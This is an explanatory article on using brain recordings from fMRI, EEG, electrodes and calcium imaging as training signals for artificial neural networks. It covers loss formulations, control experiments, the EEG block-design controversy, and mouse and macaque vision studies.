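# Neural data as a training signal for artificial learning systems

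## What a brain recording is and how it could teach a machine

Neural data are measurements of activity in a living brain, taken with anything from a fine wire beside a single cell to a scanner around the whole head. Neuroscientists collect them to understand brains. Since about 2010 a smaller group of researchers has also used them to train artificial neural networks, the layered programs behind most current image, speech and language software.

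This research addresses two questions. The first is practical, and asks whether a network learns a task better, or in a way that holds up better in unfamiliar conditions, if recordings of a brain doing the task are added to its usual training data. Brains learn too, and presumably something in them plays the part that a training goal plays for a network. The second question is whether studying brains could reveal what that something is, and whether it would be worth giving to a machine.

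### How a network learns

A small image classifier is a network that sorts photographs into categories, such as cats, dogs and trucks. It receives each photograph as a grid of numbers. It multiplies and adds these numbers in several layers, using a few thousand adjustable parameters called weights, and outputs a probability for each category. The weights start out random, so the first guesses are no better than chance.

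Training needs a score for how bad a guess is. For a photograph labelled "cat", the usual score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to "cat". A probability of 0.7 gives a score of about 0.36, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The average score over the training photographs is the loss, or objective function. The training program then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. It moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with new batches of photographs many thousands of times.

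Suppose a layer in the middle of the classifier has 50 units. Each photograph produces a pattern of 50 numbers there, which is the network's representation of the photograph. After training, two photographs of cats usually produce similar patterns, while a photograph of a truck produces a quite different one. But the labels constrain only the final output, so many internal representations fit them equally well. For example, if every dog in the training set stands on grass and nothing else does, a network that detects grass can reach as low a training loss as one that detects dogs.

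Fine-tuning continues training on new material, such as photographs of foxes and wolves, starting from the finished classifier's weights instead of random ones. Reinforcement learning replaces the labels with a reward. After each guess, the classifier receives a number, say +1 or −1, set by a rule called the reward function. This suits robots because anyone can see whether the cup reached the table, even though nobody can write down the correct motor command for every instant. Labels, rewards and target representations are all training signals because they determine how the system's weights change.

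### What the instruments measure

Researchers can show the same photographs to a person, a macaque or a mouse and record the brain's response. The data depend heavily on the recording instrument.

Neurons signal to one another with spikes, electrical pulses lasting about a millisecond. **Single-neuron electrodes** are thin probes in the brain tissue that detect these pulses directly. They sample the voltage at least 20,000 times a second, so they can time a spike to within a millisecond (Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues, 2021, *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons*). A probe can isolate cells right next to its tip, but the spikes of small populations within 100 to 300 micrometres blur together (Logothetis, 2012, *What We Can and What We Can't Do with fMRI*). Much of the error arises after the recording, when software matches each spike to a cell by the shape of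 its waveform. This "spike sorting" misses some spikes and assigns others to the wrong neuron.

**Two-photon imaging** uses a microscope and neurons genetically modified to carry a fluorescent protein. When a neuron fires, calcium flows into it, which makes the protein light up. Experimenters can follow tens of thousands of cells and find the same ones again days later. However, most studies capture only 1 to 30 frames a second, and scattered light limits the view to less than a millimetre below the surface. Bursts of spikes also produce disproportionately bright flashes, and isolated spikes often go undetected.

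Siegle and colleagues compared electrode recordings of 11,030 neurons with calcium imaging of 41,578 in the visual cortex of awake mice shown the same gratings, scenes and films. The methods agreed about which stimuli neurons preferred, but electrodes showed a larger share of neurons responding, and imaging showed neurons that were more selective. Simulating how spikes turn into calcium signals accounted for part of the difference. A classifier trained to copy the selectivity seen in imaging data would therefore also copy some effects of the imaging itself.

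**Electrocorticography (ECoG)** needs surgery but leaves the tissue intact. A surgeon lays a grid of electrodes on the surface of the cortex, and the grid picks up field potentials, the summed voltage of many neurons' inputs. The review *Functional imaging of the exposed brain* puts the spatial resolution below a centimetre, depending on the size and spacing of the electrodes, and the timing is about as good as the electronics allow. Blinks and eye movements contaminate the signal less than they do in scalp recordings. Coverage is a bigger problem, because the grid reaches only one patch of cortex, which the surgeon normally chooses according to the patient's medical needs.

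**Functional MRI (fMRI)** is the main source of human data in this field and the least direct, because it tracks blood oxygen. When neurons become more active, nearby vessels usually deliver more oxygenated blood than the tissue uses, and the surplus changes the magnetic signal. The review *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* reports that this change peaks about four to five seconds after the neural event, and that voxels, the cubes of tissue the scanner measures, are typically several millimetres across. Scientific American's *What's a Voxel and What Can It Tell Us?* estimates that one voxel can represent about a million cells. Breathing, wandering attention and the scanner itself add noise.

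More scanning will average away much of that noise, but the signal will still be an indirect measure of neural activity. Logothetis describes experiments that used electrodes and a scanner simultaneously on monkeys, and the blood response stayed strong even when spiking had stopped entirely. He concludes that the signal reflects a region's input and local processing more than its output, and that it may not distinguish excitation from inhibition. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) measured oxygen consumption alongside ordinary fMRI in 40 people. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant fMRI change, oxygen consumption changed in the opposite direction.

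In some voxels, the relationship between the fMRI signal and oxygen consumption seems to change with the task. This is worse for training than a consistent reversal, which would still allow comparisons between two photographs. In one set of voxels, the fMRI signal rose while people recalled memories and fell while they did arithmetic, yet oxygen consumption rose during both tasks. The effect was especially common in the default mode network, a set of regions that usually become less active during outward-looking tasks. The standard link between blood flow and activity is better supported in sensory cortex, so the problem probably affects recordings of people looking at pictures less than recordings of people reasoning.

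**Magnetoencephalography (MEG)** and **electroencephalography (EEG)** record brain activity from outside the head, millisecond by millisecond. Both detect synchronised synaptic currents in large populations of cortical neurons. EEG measures the voltages these currents produce on the scalp, and MEG measures the tiny magnetic fields they produce around it. The skull smears voltages, so EEG resolves activity only to within centimetres. Magnetic fields pass through almost undistorted, and the 2025 review *Superconducting Quantum Magnetometers for Brain Investigations* gives MEG a resolution of 2 to 5 millimetres. Such figures depend on an algorithm that infers the sources from the sensor readings. *Structure-function models of temporal, spatial, and spectral characteristics* classes this as an ill-posed problem, meaning that the readings alone do not determine the sources. EEG is cheap and portable,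 but muscle activity and blinks are its main sources of interference. Stray magnetic fields interfere with MEG, and conventional systems need a shielded room and sensors cooled with liquid helium.

### Encoding models and noise ceilings

To connect a recording to a network, researchers usually build an encoding model, which predicts the recorded response from the stimulus. *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework* (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025) sets out the procedure for fMRI. With the classifier, researchers would show a person a few thousand photographs in the scanner, feed the same photographs to the network, and record the 50 numbers it produces for each one. For every voxel, they would fit a weighted sum of those 50 numbers that predicts the response, with several time delays to account for the lag in blood flow. They would then test the predictions on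 photographs not used in the fitting. If the predictions beat chance in some region, some of the information in the network's layer is also present in that region. This doesn't show that the region computes anything the way the network does.

How good is a good prediction? No model can predict noise, so a perfect one would still fall short of 100%. The noise ceiling is the best score any model could reach on a given recording, and estimating it takes repeats of the same stimulus. The team behind *THINGS-data*, a public collection of responses to object photographs, repeated 100 images 12 times each in fMRI and 200 images 12 times each in MEG for this purpose. Whatever recurs across repeats counts as signal and whatever varies counts as noise. *CNeuroMod-THINGS, a densely-sampled fMRI dataset for visual neuroscience*, which has three repeats per image, uses the formula

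$$\text{noise ceiling (\%)} = 100 \times \frac{s^2}{s^2 + 1/n}$$

where *s* is the standard deviation of the signal divided by that of the noise, and *n* is the number of repeats. Suppose the signal in a voxel is half as large as the noise, so that *s* is 0.5. With one showing per image the ceiling is 20% of the variance. Three showings raise it to 43% and twelve to 75%. A model that explains 18% of the variance is thus nearly perfect in the first case and poor in the last.

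The estimate assumes that, apart from noise, the brain responds the same way each time a person is shown the same stimulus. But people get bored and remember what they have seen, and the estimate treats any resulting change in their response as noise. This is harmless when researchers want to capture the outline of a cat, but it is a problem if they want to capture a train of thought.

### The case for recordings, and the doubt

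*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a long roadmap by Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024), gives the fullest statement of the motive. It treats brain data as a form of process supervision, which rewards a model for the steps it takes as well as for its final answer, much as a teacher marks the working in a maths exam. Labels, text and demonstrations record the outcome of human thought. A network can reproduce those outcomes by a shortcut and then fail badly when conditions change, as the classifier that detects grass did. If a person's brain responds in nearly the same way to a dog on grass and a dog on sand, a network that has to reproduce this similarity cannot rely on the grass, and should generalise more as the person does.

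Mineault and colleagues expect the benefit to be greatest where ordinary supervision is hardest to get:

- tasks that resist labelling, such as moral judgement or long-term decisions
- skills people have but cannot explain, such as avoiding an accident while driving
- tasks where the procedure is itself the thing to learn, such as planning in several steps
- inner states that may not match behaviour, such as intent, malice or sycophancy

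In *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, Donoso (2026) makes a similar argument in set notation. *B* is a person's brain activity, *A* is the person's observable actions, and *B\** is the available recordings of *B*. All voluntary actions originate in the brain, so *A* is a projection of *B*, and *B* contains more than *A* does. Donoso hypothesizes that *B\** also contains useful information that never appears in *A*, and that language models trained only on text miss it.

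The argument depends on the step from *B* to *B\**. Few would dispute that brains contain more than behaviour reveals, but whether a scanner recovers any of the surplus is an empirical question. Much of what *B\** holds beyond *A* is breathing and head movement. Even the part free of such noise may not help, because a voxel that responds to dogs may also respond to grass. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Lewis, Schwab and Pitkow, 2026) includes these losses in a mathematical model. In the model, the brain's response varies from one occasion to the next, the instrument adds further noise, and the recording captures only some of the features the brain uses, which may not be the ones the task needs.

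Behaviour is also a stronger competitor to brain data than the argument allows. Researchers can show people three pictures at a time, ask how similar they are to one another, and fine-tune a vision network on the answers. Mineault and colleagues report that one network trained this way learned better from few examples and was more robust to changed conditions. That is much of the benefit expected from brain data, and it required no scanner. They accept that neural recordings need a niche where they add something to behavioural data, either because behaviour cannot reveal the information or because recordings provide it more cheaply. An early attempt to fine-tune language models on fMRI from people making moral decisions found no effect, although moral judgement ought to be such a niche. The roadmap suggests that there was too little data, which is plausible but so far untested.

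Positive results also need careful interpretation. Lewis and colleagues call the reported gains modest and note that some may come from generic regularisation. Almost any mild constraint can stop a network from fitting the quirks of its training set, even if the constraint contains no information about brains. A shuffled control tests for this by repeating the training with the recordings assigned to the wrong photographs. If the network improves just as much, the match between picture and brain response did not contribute to the gain.

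### Where the signal enters

Recordings can reach a machine by three routes, which differ in what the recording replaces or adds to.

**As a target for representations.** In neural regularisation, the classifier still trains on its labels, but its loss gains a term that penalises the 50-unit layer for representing photographs differently from the brain. In brain-tuning, researchers continue training a finished network to predict brain responses. Kapitonova and Ball (2026), in *Distilling Neural Population Geometry into Transformers and GRUs for Motor Control*, mention a more loosely related method, in which fMRI determines how heavily each misclassified photograph counts. All three methods need the recordings only during training, and the finished classifier runs on photographs alone.

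Brain recordings can provide a reward for a machine's actions. A person wearing an EEG cap watches a classifier make guesses or a robot reach for a cup. When the machine makes a mistake, the person's scalp voltage changes briefly, and a program turns that change into a negative reward. *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance* (2025) generalizes this to a function that takes a person's neural data and the state of the task and returns a label for how close to optimal the machine's behaviour was. The recording provides a grade for that behaviour but no information about how the network should represent anything, and a person must stay in the loop for as long as the machine learns from it.

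**A recording can serve as evidence about objectives**, even if the network is never trained on it. Researchers might train several copies of the classifier, each with a different loss, and see which becomes most like visual cortex. The loss used for that copy is then a candidate for what the cortex optimises. Other researchers try to infer what an animal is working towards from its behaviour, or from dopamine, a chemical messenger whose release seems to track errors in predicted reward. If such an inference succeeded, engineers could write the result into a machine as its objective, though whether they should is a separate question.

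Decoding uses the same instruments and gets most of the press coverage, but it has a different goal. A decoder turns brain activity into text or pictures, so it needs a brain recording every time it is used. The first route is meant to produce a better classifier that people can use without being scanned. The reward route does include a small decoder to recognise the reaction to an error, but only as a way to train another system. Good decoding is still encouraging for both routes because it shows that the recordings contain recoverable information.

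Comparing a finished network with a brain is also a separate activity. Many studies fit an encoding model from a network's layers to recordings and report how close its predictions come to the noise ceiling. This leaves the network's weights unchanged, and a high score does not by itself mean that raising it further would improve the network. Such comparisons become part of the third route only when someone uses them to choose between objectives. That requires more than ranking models, because several losses may produce networks that match the brain equally well.

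## How recordings become a term in the loss function

Neural regularisation adds a term to a network's loss, but raw recordings can't be used directly in that term. The responses are noisy, the neurons have no obvious counterparts among the network's units, and the classifier may have to learn from pictures the animal never saw. Researchers address these problems in a fairly standard order and do most of the work before the network starts training.

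### From responses to a training target

The recording session involves a trade-off. Showing many different photographs gives the network more to learn from, while repeating a few shows how reliable each neuron is. Zhe Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, showed mice 5,100 images, 100 of them ten times and the rest once. From the repeats they calculated a weight for each neuron *a*,

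$$w_a = \frac{\sigma_a}{\eta_a}$$

where *σ* is how much the neuron's average response varies between images, and *η* is how much its response varies between showings of the same image. This is the ratio *s* from the noise-ceiling formula, worked out for a single neuron. If a neuron varies by 2 units between images and by 4 between repeats, its weight is 0.5. A steadier neuron that varies by only 1 unit between repeats has a weight of 2.

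Weighting cannot help with images that the mice saw only once, so for those Zhe Li and colleagues replaced the recorded responses with predictions from an encoding model. This small network predicts each neuron's response from the image, the animal's pupil and its running speed, and its predictions contain no random noise. To check the method, they calculated the similarity between responses to pairs of repeated images, averaged over all ten showings. Estimates from single showings had a correlation of 0.39 with this average, compared with 0.73 for estimates from the encoding model.

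An encoding model can also predict responses to images that weren't shown in the experiment. In *Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex*, Safarani, Nix and colleagues (2021) recorded responses to about 24,000 images, fitted an encoding model to them, and used it to predict responses to all 100,000 images in their classifier's training set. The training target then comes from an artificial network fitted to a brain. It leaves out everything the encoding model fails to predict, including real visual responses, and adds the model's own biases.

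The next step is to choose which layer of the network should resemble the brain. The choice matters because the neural term directly changes only that layer and the layers below it. Safarani and colleagues fixed the choice in advance, using a layer that earlier work had found best at predicting the primary visual cortex. Zhe Li and colleagues compared five layers with the brain and let training adjust each layer's share of the comparison, with the shares adding up to one. One fairly early layer usually ended up with a share close to one.

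During training, the program calculates the classification loss on labelled photographs and the neural loss on photographs with a neural target, either alternately or together, and both gradients change the same weights. In the mouse study this roughly doubled the training time. Afterwards the researchers discard the targets and any parts of the network that existed only to predict neural responses, so the finished classifier is the same size as an ordinary one.

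### Four ways to write the neural term

The gentlest method leaves the representations alone and changes how much each training example counts. Fong, Scheirer and Cox (2018), in *Using human brain activity to guide machine learning*, applied it to support vector machines, an older kind of classifier that looks for a boundary between two categories. The machine gives each image a score, positive for "animal" and negative for "no animal". Multiplying the score by the true label, +1 or −1, gives a number *z* that is positive when the answer is right. The usual penalty, called the hinge loss, is max(0, 1 − *z*). Fong and colleagues changed it to

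$$L = \max\big(0,\ (1 - z)(1 + c_x)\big)$$

where *c* is a weight between 0 and 1 that comes from the brain's response to image *x*. An image with *z* = 0.4 normally costs 0.6. With a weight of 0.8 it costs 1.08, so training tries harder to get that image right.

The weights came from fMRI recordings of one person looking at 1,386 photographs. For each category, a separate classifier learned to estimate, from voxels in higher visual regions, the probability that the person was looking at a member of that category. This probability became *c*. Images without a clear category got a weight of zero.

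Accuracy rose significantly for all four categories tested (humans, animals, buildings and foods). The gain was larger for classifiers using hand-designed edge features than for those using features from a trained network, perhaps because the trained network already held some of the information in the recordings. The brain regions that helped were also plausible for the category. For classifiers that used edge features to recognize humans, 98% of the region combinations that included an area responsive to bodies gave above-average accuracy.

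It is less clear what the weights mean. In their 2017 preprint, Fong and colleagues took a large weight as a sign that the person recognised the object easily, though they had no data on ease of recognition. The published version gives this as one of two explanations, the other being that the response was typical of the category. Since *c* is the probability that the picture belongs to the category, members will usually get larger weights than non-members, which an engineer could arrange without brain data. Shuffling the weights among images of the same category would separate this effect from anything specific to the brain, but comparing the new loss with the ordinary hinge loss does not. The pattern across regions doesn't separate them either, because a region that detects bodies well also produces weights closer to the labels.

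Fong and colleagues acknowledge that a single number per image throws away much of what the scanner measured. Predicting the responses themselves keeps more of it. In the small classifier with a 50-unit layer, each neuron gets its own weighted sum of the 50 units, known as a linear readout, and the loss is the average squared error:

$$L_{\text{neural}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{a,i}\left(r_{ai} - \mathbf{w}_a \cdot \mathbf{f}_i - b_a\right)^2$$

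Here *r* is the response of neuron *a* to image *i*, **f** is the layer's pattern of activity, **w** and *b* are the readout's parameters, and *N* is the number of neuron–image pairs. Safarani and colleagues used a loss of this kind. It preserves information about how each neuron responds to each image, but the layer only has to contain that information somewhere, and the readout can ignore everything else. A unit that detects grass can remain in the layer, as long as the readouts for neurons whose responses don't depend on grass give it a weight of zero.

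Matching similarities closes this loophole. Zhe Li and colleagues took every pair of images and asked whether the network treated the two as alike to the same degree as the mouse brain did. They subtracted the average pattern from each image's pattern, and then calculated the cosine of the angle between the two results:

$$S_{ij} = \frac{(\mathbf{f}_i - \bar{\mathbf{f}}) \cdot (\mathbf{f}_j - \bar{\mathbf{f}})}{\lVert \mathbf{f}_i - \bar{\mathbf{f}} \rVert \, \lVert \mathbf{f}_j - \bar{\mathbf{f}} \rVert}$$

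A value of 1 means the patterns point the same way, and −1 means they are opposites. The network needs no readout and can have any number of units. If a strong grass detector makes a dog and a cow on the same lawn look too similar, the loss goes up. The measure doesn't depend on which neuron or unit does what, or on the overall strength of the activity, so two systems could match perfectly even if no unit behaves like a single neuron.

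Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) is looser still. It looks for one weighted sum of the network's units and one weighted sum of the neural signals that rise and fall together as closely as possible:

$$\rho_1 = \max_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}}\ \text{corr}(H\mathbf{a},\ Z\mathbf{b})$$

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) compares two matrices, *H* for the network's activity and *Z* for the brain's, with one row for each stimulus or moment. It finds a weighted sum of the columns of each matrix such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible, then repeats this for further pairs of sums uncorrelated with those already found. Kapitonova and Ball, who trained controllers for a simulated arm on recordings from monkey motor cortex, subtracted the average of twelve such correlations from the loss. CCA preserves patterns that the two systems share, but it allows either system to stretch or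 shrink them. A pattern that accounts for 1% of the neural activity can count as much as one that accounts for half of it, so weak and noisy patterns can have too much influence. Another danger is that, with many units and few stimuli, some combination will always correlate almost perfectly. A penalty on extreme weights lowers this risk, as does first reducing the recordings to a few main dimensions.

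### The similarity loss, worked through

Suppose a mouse's visual cortex gives two photographs, a fox and a wolf, a similarity of 0.6, while the network gives them 0.2. Zhe Li and colleagues defined the loss for the pair as

$$L_{\text{similarity}} = \left[\text{arctanh}(S^{\text{network}}) - \text{arctanh}(S^{\text{neural}})\right]^2$$

The function arctanh stretches the range from −1 to 1 into the whole number line. It turns 0.6 into 0.693 and 0.2 into 0.203, so the loss is (0.203 − 0.693)², or about 0.24. Without the stretching it would be 0.16. The effect is much greater near the ends of the scale. Similarities of 0.75 and 0.95 give a loss of 0.74, about 18 times the loss for 0 and 0.2, although the gap is 0.2 in both cases. The loss is therefore most sensitive to pairs that the brain or the network represents as nearly identical (or nearly opposite).

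To see what training does about the fox and the wolf, differentiate the loss with respect to the network's similarity *S*:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial S} = \frac{2\left[\text{arctanh}(0.2) - \text{arctanh}(0.6)\right]}{1 - 0.2^2} \approx -1.02$$

Because of the negative sign, raising the similarity lowers the loss. If **u** and **v** are the centred patterns for the fox and the wolf, each scaled to length 1, the similarity rises fastest when **u** moves in the direction **v** − 0.2**u**. This direction is perpendicular to **u**, so the fox's pattern turns towards the wolf's without getting longer, and the wolf's turns towards the fox's in the same way.

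The two patterns start 78 degrees apart, with a similarity of 0.20. A single step of size 0.1, applied directly to the patterns, turns each by almost 6 degrees, leaving them 67 degrees apart with a similarity of 0.39. The target similarity of 0.6 corresponds to 53 degrees. If the similarity had started at 0.8, the gradient would have been positive and the patterns would have turned away from each other.

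Real training is more complicated because the program can't move patterns directly. It changes weights that all the photographs share, so a change that improves the fit for the fox and the wolf may worsen it for the fox and the truck. The classification loss also changes these weights, and may push the patterns for the fox and the wolf further apart.

### How much the neural term should count

The usual way to combine the two losses is a fixed weight *α*:

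$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{neural}}$$

When the weight on the neural term is zero, the network is an ordinary classifier, and when the weight is very high, it becomes a model of visual cortex that is bad at classifying. Researchers try several weights. Kapitonova and Ball tried forty for each teacher and phased in the neural term at the start of training.

Safarani and colleagues let training find the balance instead, with two extra adjustable numbers, one for classification and one for the neural data:

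$$L = \frac{1}{\sigma_c^2}L_{\text{class}} + \frac{1}{2\sigma_n^2}L_{\text{neural}} + \log\sigma_c + \log\sigma_n$$

A large *σ* shrinks its loss, and the logarithms stop training from making both *σ*s very large. For a given neural loss *L*, the best value of *σ*ₙ² is *L*, so the weight on the neural term settles at 1/(2*L*). An error of 0.25 gets a weight of 2, and an error of 4 gets a weight of 0.125. The same calculation for classification gives the same result, so each weighted loss equals one half and neither dominates.

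This is convenient, but it reduces the weight on any target that is hard for the network to predict. Shuffled responses are very hard to predict, so the neural term probably has less weight in a shuffled control trained this way than in the real experiment. Part of the difference between the two could then come from this difference in weight rather than from the content of the neural data.

### Controls

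If a brain-trained network beats an ordinary one, controls must first rule out several mundane explanations. Each control trains the same network in the same way but with a different training signal.

| Control | What the network trains on | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No neural term | Labels alone | The network would have done as well anyway |
| Shuffled responses | Real responses assigned to the wrong images | Any mild constraint reduces overfitting |
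| Matched random targets | Artificial signals with the statistics of the recordings | Any smooth target with a few main dimensions helps |
| Another network | The activity of a trained artificial network | Any good representation helps |
| Behaviour | People's judgements or recorded movements | The recording repeats what behaviour already shows |

A poorly chosen shuffle can make neural data look more useful than it is. Reassigning whole images in a similarity table preserves the overall geometry, but scrambling each entry separately may require A to resemble B and B to resemble C while A and C are opposites. No network can satisfy that, so the control is at a disadvantage. A full shuffle also destroys category information. If cats and dogs produce different responses, correctly paired recordings repeat information already in the labels, and beating the shuffled network may only mean that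 this repetition helped. Shuffling within each category is a stricter test.

For random targets, Kapitonova and Ball generated smooth noise with the same spread of variance across dimensions as the cortical recordings, and in another version simulated spikes at realistic rates. Their behavioural teacher used the position and velocity of the monkey's hand. This is the hardest baseline for motor cortex recordings to beat, because hand movement reflects much of what motor cortex does and is far cheaper to record.

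An artificial teacher can also show how much a student network could gain. Safarani and colleagues trained one network on distorted images, so they knew it was robust, and used its responses in place of the monkey data. If its robustness had not transferred to the student, they could have learned little about monkeys from a failure with monkey data.

All these comparisons require tuning the brain and control conditions equally. Trying forty values of *α* for the brain and one for the control would give the brain an advantage by luck alone. Kapitonova and Ball tried the same range of strengths for each of their teachers. For their main statistical tests, they chose the strength on one set of training runs and measured the result on another.

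### Slow drift in the EEG experiments

The best-known failure of controls in this field began with a 2017 paper by Spampinato and colleagues. Six people wearing EEG caps looked at 2,000 photographs, 50 from each of 40 categories. A network learned to name the category from half a second of EEG and was right 82.9% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The researchers then trained an image network to reproduce the EEG network's internal representation, and presented the result as computer vision guided by the human brain.

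All 50 photographs in each category appeared in one unbroken block. EEG signals drift slowly as skin and electrodes change and as people get tired, so two recordings taken seconds apart look alike whatever is on the screen. The test photographs came from the same blocks as the training photographs, so a network could do well by recognising the block.

In *Training on the test set?*, Ren Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) found that a single millisecond of EEG picked at random from the original data was enough for about 90% accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a visual response that unfolds over time. When they recorded a new participant who saw the same photographs in random order, accuracy fell to chance. They then gave all the photographs in each random-order block the same label, regardless of what the pictures showed, and accuracy on the unfiltered data rose to as much as 100%.

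Their most relevant result for training networks didn't involve EEG. They generated a random code for each category, added noise to give each picture its own code, and trained an image network's output to match it. The match was at least as close as the one reported for the EEG code. On a new set of photographs, a classifier using the random code scored 95.9%, compared with 94.9% for one using the image network's ordinary output. Spampinato and colleagues' EEG code mostly encoded the picture's category, and any other category label would have worked as well.

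The original group replied in *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues, 2020). They conceded that drift had inflated the 83% result because they had mistakenly used unfiltered data. A newer network still reached 49% using only fast activity, between 55 and 95 cycles per second. They also tested their networks on the blank screens between blocks, where drift should still reveal the neighbouring category, and accuracy stayed within about four points of chance. In their view, Ren Li's group had created most of the drift by recording for over 23 minutes without a break, while the original sessions lasted about four minutes.

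Some of this is fair. With false block labels, Palazzo and colleagues' own random-order data gave at most about 20%, compared with the 53% they cite for Ren Li's filtered recordings, so the amount of drift probably depends on how the session is run. But the 49% still comes from test and training photographs that share a block. Filtering out slow waves doesn't remove every slow change, since a tense jaw can add fast activity for the length of a block. The blank screens are a weak test, because a network trained on responses to pictures may fail on a blank screen for reasons unrelated to drift. When Palazzo and colleagues deliberately added drift to their data, the network behind the 49% still performed well on data pooled from several people, which weakens their argument that pooling protects against drift.

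More importantly, their networks performed at chance on their own random-order recordings when they used the correct labels. They blame the random design for suppressing the brain's response. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) recorded one person's EEG during 1,000 random-order presentations of each of the 40 categories, and accuracy was only marginally above chance. Such recordings probably contain some category information, but far too little to support the original claims.

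Most researchers now accept the criticism in principle. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends splitting data by session, block or person, and never by shuffling individual trials. Still, the problem keeps coming back. In *CrossPT-EEG* (2024), a dataset that again groups pictures by category, accuracy is noticeably higher for the first few test images, which were recorded soonest after the training images. In *Handwriting decoding as a challenging motor task for EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a decoder for imagined letters confuses neighbours in the alphabet such as f and g, which seems to reflect recording order more than handwriting. *CoupleFlow* (2026), a study of decoding which speaker a listener is attending to, estimates that recognising the trial inflates accuracy by 16.7 to 31.5 percentage points.

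### A decoder that did not need the brain

A system can also score well without any flaw in the recordings. In *The Capacity of Thought* (2026), Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues connected fMRI recordings of people listening to stories to Llama 3.2, a small language model. The system picked the next word of a story from 100 candidates, given the scan and a few preceding words. It was correct 42.86% of the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

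When the researchers replaced every fMRI value with zero, accuracy stayed at about 43%, because the language model was predicting words from the preceding text. Suvakovic and colleagues had anticipated this and hidden half of the words during training to force the system to use the scan, but this wasn't enough.

They believe that the fMRI signal affected the output but was too poorly processed to help, because accuracy was marginally worse with it than without. Such a small difference is weak evidence for that. The score of 42.86%, and the 54.29% for having the right word among the top ten, match 15 and 19 correct answers out of 35. If the test was that small, its results could not show whether the signal was slightly harmful or useless.

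Zeroing the input takes minutes and would suit any system that reads brain activity while it runs, such as a program that turns EEG into rewards for a robot. It won't work on a finished classifier trained with neural regularisation, because that classifier has no brain input to remove. Researchers instead have to break the link between pictures and brain responses, then train again.

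## Image recognition networks trained with recordings from visual cortex

Image recognition suits neural regularisation because animals and networks can be shown the same photographs, and because ordinary networks are vulnerable to image changes that mostly don't affect animals. Speckle or blur that hardly bothers a person can ruin a network's accuracy. Networks can also be misled by adversarial attacks, in which a program calculates a tiny change to the pixels that will push the network towards a wrong answer. In *Leveraging the Human Ventral Visual Stream to Improve Neural Network Robustness*, Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) show a photograph of a llama that looks the same to a person after the attack, but that an ordinary network labels a Komodo lizard with 99.63% confidence.

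Experimenters can measure a network's accuracy on clean images, its accuracy on distorted images, and its resistance to adversarial attacks. Several of the networks below improved on one of these measures but got worse on another.

The choice of brain region also matters. In primates, visual signals reach the primary visual cortex (V1) first, where neurons respond to simple features such as edges. The signals continue through areas V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. This route is called the ventral stream, and neurons' responses to an object depend less on its position, size and viewpoint further along it. The first experiments used V1, and later ones used areas further along the stream.

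### Mouse recordings and random noise

Zhe Li and colleagues used two-photon imaging to record about 8,000 cells at a time in V1 of awake mice. The mice could run on a treadmill while greyscale photographs, shrunk to 64 by 36 pixels, appeared for half a second each. Mice have less sophisticated vision than primates, but the genetic tools available for them allow recordings on this scale. The researchers averaged the similarities between neural responses to different photographs over eight sessions, which was reasonable because sessions on different days and in different animals gave much the same pattern.

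The researchers trained ResNet18, a standard 18-layer network, to classify greyscale versions of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The mice never saw these pictures. During training, the network alternated between labelled CIFAR-10 pictures and pairs of the photographs that the mice had seen.

The researchers trained the networks on clean pictures, then tested them on pictures with increasing amounts of random pixel noise. At the highest noise level, a network trained on labels alone classified about 20% of the pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10%. Adding the neural term raised accuracy to about 50%, but slightly lowered it on clean pictures. A 34-layer network trained on the 100 categories of CIFAR-100 showed the same benefit. Giving the neural term a weight of 2 made almost no difference, but resistance to noise rose steadily at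 higher weights.

Two other training signals also helped, though less than the mouse recordings: a shuffled table of similarities, and a signal from VGG-19, an artificial network trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. Zhe Li and colleagues used the VGG layer that earlier work had found most similar to V1, so the mouse recordings contributed something that a V1-like artificial layer did not. It is less clear how much the recordings added beyond the shuffled table, which Li and colleagues call "shuffled" in one place and "random" in another. If they scrambled each entry separately, no network could have matched the table, which would have put this control at a disadvantage.

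The boost depended on denoising. The network did not improve as much when the researchers built the similarity table from the raw responses instead of the encoding model's predictions. They attribute this to the variability of the raw responses, which is plausible given how poorly responses to single showings predicted the averages. But the predictions came from a small artificial network fitted to mouse data, so some of the benefit could have come from that network's design.

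The results against adversarial attacks were more modest. For each of 1,000 test pictures, the researchers searched for the smallest change that would alter the network's answer, measured by the largest change to any one pixel. The median was 0.0025 for the labels-only network, 0.0028 with the VGG teacher, 0.0030 with the shuffled table and 0.0034 with the mouse data. The shuffled table therefore gave roughly half the gain of the mouse data. Adversarial training, which adds attacked pictures to the training set, reached 0.029, more than eight times the figure for the mouse-trained network. Zhe Li and colleagues argue that adversarial training takes a lot of computation and protects mainly against the kind of change it was trained on, whereas their method targets no particular attack. This is a fair reason to combine the two methods, as they suggest, but the neural term is not a competitive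 defence by itself.

### Macaque recordings and fourteen distortions

Safarani and colleagues used monkeys, a more natural choice than mice for training a network to recognise what people recognise, and tested more kinds of image distortion than random noise. They recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques over 32 sessions. The monkeys earned juice by keeping their eyes on a central spot while 15 photographs appeared one after another, for 120 milliseconds each. Each neuron's response to a photograph was the number of spikes it fired between 40 and 160 milliseconds after the photograph appeared.

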